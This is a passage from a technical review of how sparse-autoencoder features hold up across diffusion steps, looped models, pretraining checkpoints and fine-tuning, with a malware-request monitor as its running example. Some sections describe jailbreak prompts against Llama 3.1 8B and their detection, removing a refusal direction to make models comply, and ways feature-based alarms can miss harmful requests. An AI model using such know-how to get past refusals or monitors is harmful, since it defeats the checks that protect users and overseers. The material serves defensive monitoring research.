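In the first term, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, so an activation with a typical error contributes 1. In the second term, fᵢ is the coefficient of latent i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that latent fires. The logarithm gives rare latents more weight. It is 2.2 for a latent that fires on 10% of examples, 6.9 for one that fires on 0.1%, and negative for one that fires on more than half.

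Suppose a familiar activation has a typical error and two active latents, each with a coefficient of 1 and a firing rate of 10%. Its energy is 1 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 5.4. If a typo doubles the error and activates a third latent with a firing rate of 0.1%, the energy rises to 2 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 6.9 = 13.3.

The average energy was 528 for clean stories, 569 for stories with typos in half the words, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. If the formula is taken literally, nearly all of each total comes from the second term, since the first is about 1 for a typical activation. The score would then mostly measure how strongly rare latents fire.

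The energy score separated clean stories from misspelled ones with an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard alternative, measures how far an activation lies from the training average relative to the usual spread. Its AUROCs were 0.762 and 0.982. SAEs trained from three other random seeds gave nearly the same energy distributions, so the energy score is more reproducible than many individual latents. It separated clean and misspelled stories less clearly for Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably seen many typos in training.

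A high score indicates that the input is unusual for the dictionary. It doesn't identify which latents have become unreliable, and a low score doesn't guarantee that they all still work. For example, if a common latent has absorbed requests for ransomware, those requests can get a low score. A rare malware latent raises the score whenever it fires, even when it fires correctly. Suresh and colleagues also restrict the method to SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients, because TopK limits how many latents can fire.

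They applied the same idea to 9,938 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of these prompts succeeded, and the successful ones activated more latents at their final token than the failed ones. A detector based on the number of extra latents, without the energy score, distinguished successful prompts from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing "failed". Every prompt in this test was adversarial, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary chats.

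Fine-tuning the model on these patterns worked better than detecting them. Suresh and colleagues trained Llama so that its latents on successful prompts resembled the average pattern on refused ones. On new prompts from the same collection, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model's general knowledge and its refusals of harmless requests barely changed.

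## Features across the denoising steps of diffusion models

The inputs to each layer of an image-generating diffusion model change during every run, whereas in the transfer tests researchers decided when to change them. The model starts from random noise. At each step, a network uses the text prompt and the step number to estimate the noise in the current picture, and the model removes part of that noise. After about 50 steps, the image is finished. The network's weights stay the same throughout, but a given layer processes almost pure noise at the first step and a nearly complete image at the last. Researchers can therefore test a feature under large, repeatable changes in input without retraining the model.

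Whether a latent can stay the same from step to step depends first on the dictionary. Researchers have tried four main designs:

| Dictionary | When a latent fires | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each step | New rule at each step | New at each step |
| One for all steps | Same rule at every step | Same at every step |
| One for all steps, with the step number as an input | Rule depends on the step | Same at every step |
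| One for the whole sequence of steps | One coefficient for the whole sequence | Depends on the step |

### Separate dictionaries for each step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate TopK SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in three blocks (groups of layers) of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the latents, they generated 40,000 images and used other vision models to outline the objects. They named a latent after an object if the area where the latent fired matched the object's outline well enough.

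They then used the latents to predict where each object in a prompt would appear in the finished image. At the first step, the predicted and actual outlines already overlapped by 0.26 on average (shared area divided by combined area), although the model's own estimate of the final image showed nothing recognizable. The overlap rose until the middle step and then levelled off.

To find out when the layout could still change, they strengthened an object's latents in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. Across the whole image, they also strengthened latents for a cartoon look, for paintings, and for sea and sand.

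| Step of the edit | Object appeared in the chosen quarter | Image became more similar to the chosen style |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Last | 23% | 78% |

The layout edits would succeed 25% of the time by chance. The style edits were scored leniently, because any increase in similarity counted as a success. Early style edits mostly rearranged the image, and late ones changed little except texture. The layout edits were ten times stronger at the first step than at the middle one. This may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because one middle-step edit meant to move a book turned a teacup into a book instead.

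At the last step, the latents showed the layout very accurately, but editing them no longer moved anything in the image. A latent can therefore keep detecting a concept after it stops affecting the output.

Tinaz and colleagues caution that latents from different steps aren't directly comparable, because each step has its own dictionary. They matched latents across steps by how similar their labels were. The cartoon latent is number 1722 in all three dictionaries, probably because the SAEs started from the same random weights, as Ghosh and colleagues' may have, and this latent developed similarly in each. The matched latents for the other two styles have different numbers.

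Some labels also became narrower. At the middle step, the predicted outline of a church covered the whole building, but at the last step it left out the doors and windows, which may have had their own latents by then. This resembles feature splitting, but the activations and the dictionary both differ between steps, so either could be the cause.

### One dictionary for all steps

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained one SAE per block on activations from all 50 denoising steps, without giving it the step number. The SAEs explained about 80% of the variance in each of two blocks of a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects.

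To remove unwanted concepts, they scored every latent at each denoising step by its share of the total activation on images with the concept, minus its share on images without it. They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring latents, usually one per step for a style and about two for an object. Afterward, a classifier failed to recognize the unwanted style in 97% of images but still recognized other styles in 99%. For objects, the figures were 84% and 90%.

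The selection starts again at every step, so these results don't establish that a latent kept its concept. One latent could represent butterflies at step 5 and another at step 80. One could check this with the existing scores by counting how often the same latent ranks first at both steps.

In a separate test, a classifier using all the latents recognized objects more accurately as denoising went on. Accuracy on styles began to rise only around step 30 of 100, which fits the order Tinaz and colleagues found.

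The SAE was trained on runs of 50 steps but also worked on runs of 100, probably because the extra steps resembled those used in training. But when Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, their method removed those styles in almost every image and the other styles in only 51%. Some of the new styles may have had no suitable latent.

### Adding the step number

A dictionary can also take the step number as an input. *TIDE* (2025) uses it to scale and shift each activation before encoding. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input. In the part of the model that processes text, transcoders without the step number had twice the error of those with it or needed several times as many active features. Cywiński and Deja's SAEs fitted well without the step number, so the benefit seems to depend on the model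 and the layer.

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0, a larger image generator. A small adapter adjusts the activations from each block, and an offset that depends mainly on the step makes each latent easier or harder to activate. The shared dictionary explained 60% of the variance, compared with 51% for four separate published dictionaries of the same size. But Lei and Yao ran the separate dictionaries on the one-step generator they were made for, so the difference doesn't show the effect of sharing alone.

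Lei and Yao selected the ten latents most specific to each of eight kinds of object. When they shifted the range of steps used for the selection, about eight or nine of the ten stayed the same. When they changed the starting noise for the images, only about seven did. Removing the step-dependent offset lowered the overlap between step ranges only from 0.735 to 0.720, so the offset contributed little to this stability.

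Comparing individual steps revealed more change. In one block, the overlap between a concept's top five latents and its top five at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. Some latents in early blocks faded while others in later blocks became active. The fading latents may still have kept their meaning. For example, a latent for the outline of a horse could keep detecting outlines while the model increasingly relied on latents for the horse's coat.

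Lei and Yao also removed nudity by suppressing the same ten latents per block throughout a run. A detector flagged 59 of 142 images from the original model and one after the intervention. So a fixed set of latents was enough to remove the concept. But because the layout forms early, suppressing the latents in the first few steps may account for most of the effect, regardless of what they represented later.

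They also derive why a latent with a fixed direction can have different effects. Increasing the latent slightly changes the path of denoising in proportion to

κσJD

D is the decoder direction, σ is the typical size of the block's activations, and κ is a factor that depends on the noise level. The matrix J describes how the rest of the network responds to a small change at that block, and it varies with the image, the prompt and the step. Only D is the same everywhere. The argument about J also applies to language models, where Hoang and colleagues found that few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction.

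### One latent for the whole run

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, model the dependence between steps directly. They take the activations of each image patch at six points in a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A linear formula predicts each activation from the previous one, leaving a remainder:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

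The SAE encodes the first activation and the five remainders together, so each latent has one coefficient for the whole run. Its direction can change from step to step:

φᵢ = Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

Here φᵢ is the latent's direction at step i, and uᵢ is what the latent adds at that step. If a necklace first appears at the fourth point, its latent needs a nonzero u only at that point, because W carries the signal to later points. An SAE trained on the original activations would have to represent the necklace again at every later point.

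Each latent therefore covers the whole run by design, which doesn't show that the model keeps one concept throughout. The fitted formula is better evidence about the model. It explained 67% of the variance in later activations, compared with 57% for copying the previous activation, so much of what the layer represents persists. The formula's advantage could come from changing directions or only from fading signals. Most of the change in direction happened in the first 10 to 15 steps, after which activations differed mainly in scale. A change in scale could still push a latent across a fixed alarm threshold, even if its direction stayed the same.

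Yeung and colleagues tested whether latents reflect when something enters an image by switching the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They did this at one of four steps for 290 pairs of prompts, then trained a classifier to identify the step from the change in the latents, a task with a chance accuracy of 25%.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy, all latents | Accuracy, five latents |
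|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, using remainders | 47% | 45% | 40% |
| Whole run, using original activations | 58% | 31% | 33% |
| Separate for each step, using remainders | 44% | 63% | 42% |
| Shared by all steps | 53% | 35% | 32% |

All four used similar numbers of active latents. The separate dictionaries did best with all latents because each latent belongs to one step, so knowing which latent is active reveals the step. This also makes it impossible to follow a latent from one step to another. The shared dictionary reconstructed activations better than the separate dictionaries, but the separate ones had been trained to reconstruct remainders, so this comparison isn't clean either.

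In the closest test of a frozen dictionary, Yeung and colleagues took one trained only on the first step and applied it unchanged to the rest. They used this and other dictionaries to steer images towards a new prompt and compared the results at equal amounts of visible change. Similarity to the prompt rose by 0.25 with the first-step dictionary, 0.20 with the shared one, 0.34 with the one using remainders and 0.32 with no dictionary. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, so the first-step dictionary was not measurably worse than one trained on every step. However, the test combined many latents and couldn't detect a change in the meaning of any single one.

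Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that what their latents mean is still an open question. The five latents most informative about the kind of edit predicted it barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.513.

### Language models that reuse their layers

Looped language models have a direct counterpart to denoising steps, because they pass each activation through the same block of layers several times before choosing the next token. An ordinary language model applies each layer only once per token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examines Huginn, a looped model with two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it.

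In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) followed eight such models from loop to loop. They counted an activation as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter the size of its first. In Huginn and two other models that receive the prompt again in every loop, activations settled for 98% to 100% of tokens. In Ouro, which receives the prompt only once, they settled for 93% to 96% of tokens in the larger base model but only 10% to 19% in the smaller one. Attention heads kept their roles across loops in all eight models. The study didn't use SAEs or probes, so it doesn't show whether features are stable too.

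*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies each model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. At every depth of Huginn's loop, the most likely token under this readout matched the model's final output at 15% to 25% of positions. In Ouro, the match rate was 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop and 64% to 71% at the end of each loop, where training had directly required a readable prediction. A fixed readout can therefore fail in the middle of a loop even if it works at the end.

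Agreement between late loops can also be trivial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, point out that once an activation stops changing, every later loop gives a dictionary the same input and so activates the same latents. If this happens at loop 10, perfect agreement between loops 20 and 30 is not evidence about the first nine loops, where the model did its computation. The same caution applies to late denoising steps, where activations change little in direction.

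Other models reason by feeding activations back in as inputs instead of writing out words. *Beyond Dense States* (2026) builds sparse features into each of these reasoning steps, and removing a few strongly active ones badly damages the model's reasoning. This shows that the features matter, but it doesn't show that any of them means the same thing at the first and last steps. Nobody seems to have followed individual features across the steps of either these models or diffusion models.

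Correcting for the step number is unlikely to help much with ordinary chats. In a diffusion model, the step number indicates how much noise remains, and so roughly how the activations will differ. A token's position in a chat is a weaker guide, because token 5,000 could be part of a recipe in one chat and program code in another. Looped models have a step number, but some, including Ouro, can stop after fewer loops on some tokens. An owner who runs the malware monitor on such a model would have to measure the latent's recall at every loop where the model might stop.

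## Features across pretraining checkpoints

A language model's weights change at every step of pretraining, so a dictionary fitted to one checkpoint may not fit the next. Researchers who refit the dictionary need a rule for matching new latents to old ones, and the rule they choose affects how stable the features appear. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, whose developer published 154 checkpoints of each model, from random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000.

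### Dictionaries that inherit their weights

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, introduced SAE-Track, which trains an SAE on the first checkpoint and then initializes each later checkpoint's SAE with the trained weights of the previous one. They treat latents with the same index as the same latent across checkpoints. For Pythia 410M, the first SAE needed 300 million training tokens and each later one needed at most 15 million.

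The method relies on activations changing gradually. Suppose the gradient is never longer than G, and moving the weights by some distance moves an activation by at most M times that distance. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηMG

This bound covers a single training step. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the first few, and for much of training Xu and colleagues used only every fifth one, so the bound between neighbouring dictionaries is 5,000 times looser. They treat the bound as motivation for the method and acknowledge that real training may not meet its assumptions.

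One study describes three phases of pretraining. During initialization and warm-up, some latents already fire on a single word, such as "century", and most others look like noise. In the emergent phase, latents form for broader concepts, such as one for user authentication that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". In the convergent phase, the single-word and concept latents both stabilize.

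Xu and colleagues also sorted the histories of 256 randomly chosen latents into three patterns. "Maintaining" latents keep responding to the same word, "shifting" latents move to another word or a broader concept, and "grouping" latents start as noise and come to fire on one word or concept. A latent can also become narrower while its word stays the same. One latent initially fired on "firm" in phrases such as "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end its strongest examples were all about companies.

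One measure of how a feature forms uses the 25 tokens on which a latent fires most strongly at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint, it compares how similar these tokens' activations are to each other with how similar random tokens' activations are. Similarity was high from the start for single-word latents and rose gradually for concept latents. Because the tokens are chosen using the final dictionary, this measure can show final features forming but not earlier ones disappearing.

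### Directions that turn after the meaning has settled

Most decoder directions started far from their final direction, moved towards it quickly in the emergent phase and changed little late in training. Some kept changing after the latent's strongest examples had come to share one meaning. A latent's label can therefore stay correct even though its decoder direction has changed since the label was assigned.

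Inherited weights could distort this result in either direction. Each latent starts at its old position and gets little further training, so it may stay there even if a fresh dictionary would have no such latent, which would make features look more continuous than they are. But further training can move latents even when the model hasn't changed, as happened when Gerasimov and colleagues tuned their pooled dictionary. Training the SAE for another 15 million tokens on the same checkpoint could measure this second effect.

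Xu and colleagues ran two other controls. In one, the last SAE in the series had a similar loss, explained variance and L0 to one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, though these averages are weak evidence about individual latents. In the other, they started from the final SAE, worked backwards through the checkpoints and got similar curves, so early dictionaries hadn't just used up the latents that later features needed. But each dictionary still started from its neighbour's weights, so this control can't show how much of the continuity comes from reusing weights.

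Xu and colleagues also list cases in which tracking fails. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in almost the same direction early in training, which disrupted the latents' identities. They present SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics and don't guarantee that every latent index keeps the same feature.

### Separate dictionaries matched by firing

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE for each of seven checkpoints, in four layers each of Pythia 160M and 410M, so that no SAE inherited latents from an earlier one. They matched latents at neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. Latents appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

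At step 1,000, the latents that persisted already fired in patterns resembling their final ones, but their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to the final directions and kept turning for most of training. The matching rule partly guarantees the similarity in firing, because it keeps only latents that fire similarly. It doesn't use directions, so the change in direction independently supports Xu and colleagues' finding that directions keep turning.

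Stecher and colleagues then tested the cost of old directions. They took about 50 persistent latents per model and replaced parts of the final dictionary with their values from step 1,000. The table shows the increase in the model's prediction loss, in nats (a unit of log-probability):

| Change to the persistent latents | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Old decoder directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
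| Old encoder rows | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Old directions did slightly more damage than removal. This makes sense if they are nearly perpendicular to the new ones, because the reconstruction then lacks the right vector and contains a wrong one. Old encoder rows did less damage, which is somewhat more encouraging for an alarm that depends on when a latent fires.

In Pythia 160M, almost all of the damage from removing latents came from 19 with no clear meaning, many of which fired on broken characters or fragments of text. Removing the 32 latents with convincing descriptions increased the loss by only 0.001 nats. Persistence, importance and interpretability therefore don't necessarily occur together.

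Narrow latents rarely lasted. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the quarter of latents whose firing was most varied at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter whose firing was least varied. But some of these losses may come from the SAEs rather than the model. Each SAE was trained on at most 256,000 tokens, whereas Lim and colleagues found that agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds rises along an S-shaped curve as training approaches a billion tokens. Stecher and colleagues also counted only latents that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens, which would exclude a latent for malware requests.

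Features also changed later in training. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, the number of active SAE latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. Training the SAE ten times longer gave almost the same number, so an undertrained SAE doesn't explain the drop. The model's activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions.

### How crosscoders work

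A crosscoder is trained on all the chosen checkpoints at once. It runs the same token through each saved model, combines the resulting activations into one list of coefficients, and rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

Here xₜ is the activation at checkpoint t. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ, but their outputs are added together, so all checkpoints share f. The basic loss is

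L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖

where dᵢₜ is latent i's decoder direction at checkpoint t. Its length can vary, and the penalty includes that length. Without this factor, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. The factor also makes it costly to keep a latent at a checkpoint where it contributes nothing, so its direction there shrinks towards zero. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

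‖dᵢ₂‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

A value near 0 means the latent belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

A crosscoder's features don't need to be matched across checkpoints after training, but in the basic design each latent has the same coefficient at every checkpoint for a given input. The crosscoder can therefore show that a feature's direction has changed or that the feature has faded, but not that different inputs now activate it. It is also awkward to use for monitoring, because the encoder needs activations from the old versions of the model as well as the current one.

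### How the penalty can distort the comparison

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. Suppose a concept has strength 0.3 at an early checkpoint and 2 at a late one, and a latent represents it with a coefficient of 1. If the latent's decoder direction at the early checkpoint has length n, that checkpoint contributes (0.3 − n)² + λn to the loss. This is smallest at n = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the length is 0 at the early checkpoint and 1.7 at the late one. The relative decoder norm is then 1, even though 13% of the concept's combined strength is at the early checkpoint.

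The penalty also doesn't favour keeping a shared concept in one latent. If the concept has strength 1 at both checkpoints, the penalty is 2λ whether one latent has two directions of length 1 or two latents each cover one checkpoint. A limit on the number of active latents favours the shared version, because it uses one active latent instead of two. The next section covers crosscoders of this kind in comparisons of base and chat models.

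In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) observed such splitting over time. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. Three latents in one crosscoder responded to repeated passages of text, but each existed only during its own stretch of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent for this concept was active at any checkpoint, and larger dictionaries divided the same period among more latents. When a feature seems to disappear, another latent may therefore have replaced it. Ge and colleagues think small changes in firing account for the separate latents, and they report that splitting is rare and mostly affects latents that fire often.

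Their penalty differs from the basic one, but it also discourages weak contributions. To check whether decoder norms are still informative, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent fires. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so a large norm usually means the concept is easy to read from that checkpoint.

Results also depend on which checkpoints are included. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a crosscoder to the weights of the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. In Pythia 1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when checkpoints before step 256 were left out. The crosscoder's penalty also favors splitting latents over time. The penalty for a latent with average use u across tokens and checkpoints is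 u(1 + u/0.01), so one latent with u = 0.02 has a penalty of 0.06, while two with u = 0.01 have a combined penalty of 0.04. The timing of the main change was more consistent. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for Pythia models, it fell in the same window, from 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, and in the other it fell in an adjacent window.

### Emergence and rotation

Ge and colleagues found two main patterns in how latents develop. Some latents existed in the randomly initialized model, weakened briefly around step 128, recovered and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that help continue a repeated sequence appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

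Most latents that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the 66% maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later. These results differ greatly from Stecher and colleagues' survival rates, but the two studies have opposite biases. Stecher and colleagues used independent SAEs, which can lose a feature that the model keeps. Ge and colleagues started all the decoders from the same random values, which may help a latent stay aligned across checkpoints.

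Ge and colleagues found that feature directions before step 1,000 were almost perpendicular to those after it. The directions then turned more gradually, and the final ones still resembled those from soon after step 1,000. They call this step a universal turning point, but their result includes features that barely existed before it. A vector close to zero can point almost anywhere, so the sharp turn may mostly reflect features appearing. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence that existing features drift.

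The overall results were similar for two other random seeds of Pythia 160M, for a different text collection and with only 16 checkpoints. A GPT-2 model also showed the change around step 1,000. These controls support the timing of the change, but they don't show that the same individual latents would appear again. Retraining a dictionary on an unchanged model often replaces many of its latents.

### From single words to grammar

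A long decoder direction shows that a latent is present, but not that the model uses it for a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared latents by their effect on grammar. Their tests ask a model to choose between a correct and an incorrect verb, as in "The octopi have" and "The octopi has". A latent's indirect effect, IE, is how much ablating it shifts the model's preference towards the wrong verb. They estimate this from gradients and define the relative indirect effect for two checkpoints as

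|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

If ablating a latent shifts the preference by 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.6 at the second, the value is 0.75. The formula uses only the size of each shift, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at the other gets 0.5, the same value as a latent whose effect didn't change.

Bayazit and colleagues checked the relative indirect effect by ablating the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time. Its average correlation with the ratio of the actual effects was about 0.95. The relative decoder norm's average correlation was 0.79 on Pythia 1B and 0.84 on OLMo 1B, and in one early comparison its correlation was only 0.32. This test somewhat favours the relative indirect effect, because they chose the latents by their estimated indirect effects.

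In Pythia 1B, many important latents after 1 billion training tokens detected word fragments such as "-ans" or specific nouns such as "woman". By 4 billion tokens, some latents detected broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. Task accuracy then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the important latents kept changing. New ones detected nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", and prepositions.

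During pretraining, BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, shifted from latents for single languages to latents shared across languages. An early checkpoint had an English-only latent for main verbs, while a later one had a latent for phrases such as "accustomed to" in several languages. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of their most important latents. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation.

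The annotators described latents without seeing their relative indirect effects, which reduces the risk that they found abstraction where they expected it. Three random seeds gave consistent reconstructions, but this doesn't show that the same latents appeared each time. Feeding the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions back into Pythia raised the model's loss by 0.54 nats at the final checkpoint, so the reconstructions lack information that the finished model uses.

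### A fixed feature with a new effect

A latent's indirect effect can change even if the latent doesn't, because it also depends on the weights that come after it. He and colleagues show this for the last step of the model. If h is the last activation and w the unembedding weights for a word, the word's score is h · w. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The middle term is the part due to the weights alone. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe on h could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. In small models trained for comparison, a higher learning rate for the unembedding closed a similar gap sooner. A latent's indirect effect can therefore rise because later weights learn to use it.

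### Fading when the training data changes

Pretraining usually uses a broad mixture of data throughout, but developers later train models on narrower tasks. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case. They trained an image model on five pairs of object classes, one pair after another, and applied a crosscoder to the five resulting checkpoints. The model became worse at the earlier pairs.

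They consider three possible causes. A feature may turn towards other features, so that their signals mix. It may fade, meaning that its direction gets shorter. Or later layers may keep reading the old direction after the feature has moved. To measure the first two, they use a feature's allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (dᵢ · dᵢ)² / Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so C is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all others. Two directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees each have a capacity of 0.8. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, although the angle hasn't changed.

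In the image model's second-to-last layer, overlap between the important features stayed fairly stable, but the features faded when training moved on. Masip and colleagues then built new classifiers from the features' current directions. This should have restored accuracy if the only problem was that the old classifiers used outdated directions. It worked for the first pair of classes but barely helped with the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. The evidence is preliminary, because a crosscoder's penalty can shorten the direction of a weak feature, and Masip and colleagues haven't tested how much their results depend on the crosscoder. An owner can refit an alarm when a feature's direction changes, but if the fading is real, refitting will help little with faded features because they leave little signal to detect.

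## Old dictionaries applied to updated models

After pretraining, developers turn a base model into a chat model. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. Later updates repeat these steps with new data. After each update, the owner of the malware monitor can either refit the dictionary or keep the old one. Refitting takes a lot of compute and replaces many latents even when the model hasn't changed. Keeping the old dictionary preserves the latents and their labels, but they may no longer fit the updated model.

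### Base dictionaries on chat models

Early evidence favoured keeping the old dictionary. In 2024, researchers trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral 7B and another on the chat version, then fed each SAE's reconstructions into the chat model. The model's prediction loss on ordinary text rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base SAE and to 1.78 with the chat SAE. A small Qwen model gave a similar result. The first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was an exception, and the weights of its base and chat versions differed unusually widely. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also performed well in tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

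The base SAE did worse than the chat SAE on other measures in the Mistral experiment. It explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE, and used 126 active latents per token instead of 101. The researchers also excluded tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and which the transferred SAEs reconstructed badly.

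Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a dictionary reconstructs the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removing it makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. For the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, the base dictionary's reconstruction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original direction. Further training the dictionary on chat data raised the cosine to 0.98. About 26% of the first reconstruction's squared length is perpendicular to the refusal direction, compared with 4% of the second's.

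They also measured the loss on the chat model's own replies. At layer 15, it rose from 0.299 to 0.445 with the base dictionary and to 0.321 with the adapted one, so the base dictionary increased the loss by almost seven times as much. These results are 0.98 and 1.00 when expressed as "loss recovered", a scale on which 0 means replacing the activation with zeros and 1 means leaving it alone. Zeroing a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable dictionary scores well on this scale. Yeo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for their purpose because they search for latents in prompts, where the two dictionaries had more similar losses.

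Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *DLM-Scope* on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions, then inserted both into the instruction-tuned model. The two SAEs behaved almost identically at five of the six layers they tested. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE increased the loss more than the tuned SAE did, especially on the model's own answers to instructions.

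Compression also changes a model while its dictionary stays the same. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests the published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B on a version of the model with half of its weights removed. The unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with a pruning method called Wanda and to 7.7% with a method that removes the smallest weights. The paper recommends keeping existing dictionaries after moderate pruning with Wanda. The error with Wanda is still small in absolute terms, but it is more than double the error before pruning.

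### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked at the latents instead of the reconstruction. The starting point was the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, with Google's published SAEs for it. Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy on each of four tasks, then ran the same test texts through the old and new models. The table shows the average cosine between the two models' activations, and between their latent coefficients, at layer 22 of 26:

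| Fine-tuning task | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents changed less in earlier layers. For logical inference, the cosine similarity at layer 7 was 0.874 for the latents and 0.996 for the activations.

Latents can change this much while activations stay this similar partly because activations at different tokens often share a large component. Suppose this component makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and doesn't change, while the other 10% depends on the text. If the text-dependent parts before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of only 0.6, the cosine for the whole activation is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. An SAE can represent the shared component with its learned offset, so its latents mostly describe the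 part that changed.

Firing thresholds can magnify small changes further. Suppose two latents each have a threshold of 1. Before fine-tuning, their values are 1.05 and 0.95, so only the first fires. Afterwards, their values are 0.95 and 1.05, so only the second fires. The cosine similarity between the old and new values is 0.995 before the threshold is applied and 0 after.

A low cosine between latents therefore doesn't prove that any of them has changed its meaning. It does suggest that more has changed than a few weak latents crossing their thresholds, because strongly firing latents contribute most to the cosine. Chopra reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how sensitive the SAE is to any change.

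The test sets are also small and narrow. Each of the three main tasks had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while tool calling had 50 and 13. Because the test examples came from the same tasks as the training data, the results don't show how much the latents change on unrelated chats, which make up most of a monitor's input.

Chopra also concludes that training on harmful requests acts mainly on early layers, because 30 latents switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. The analysis picked the ten latents that switched most often for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the total number of latents that switched.

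### Old latents firing on new inputs

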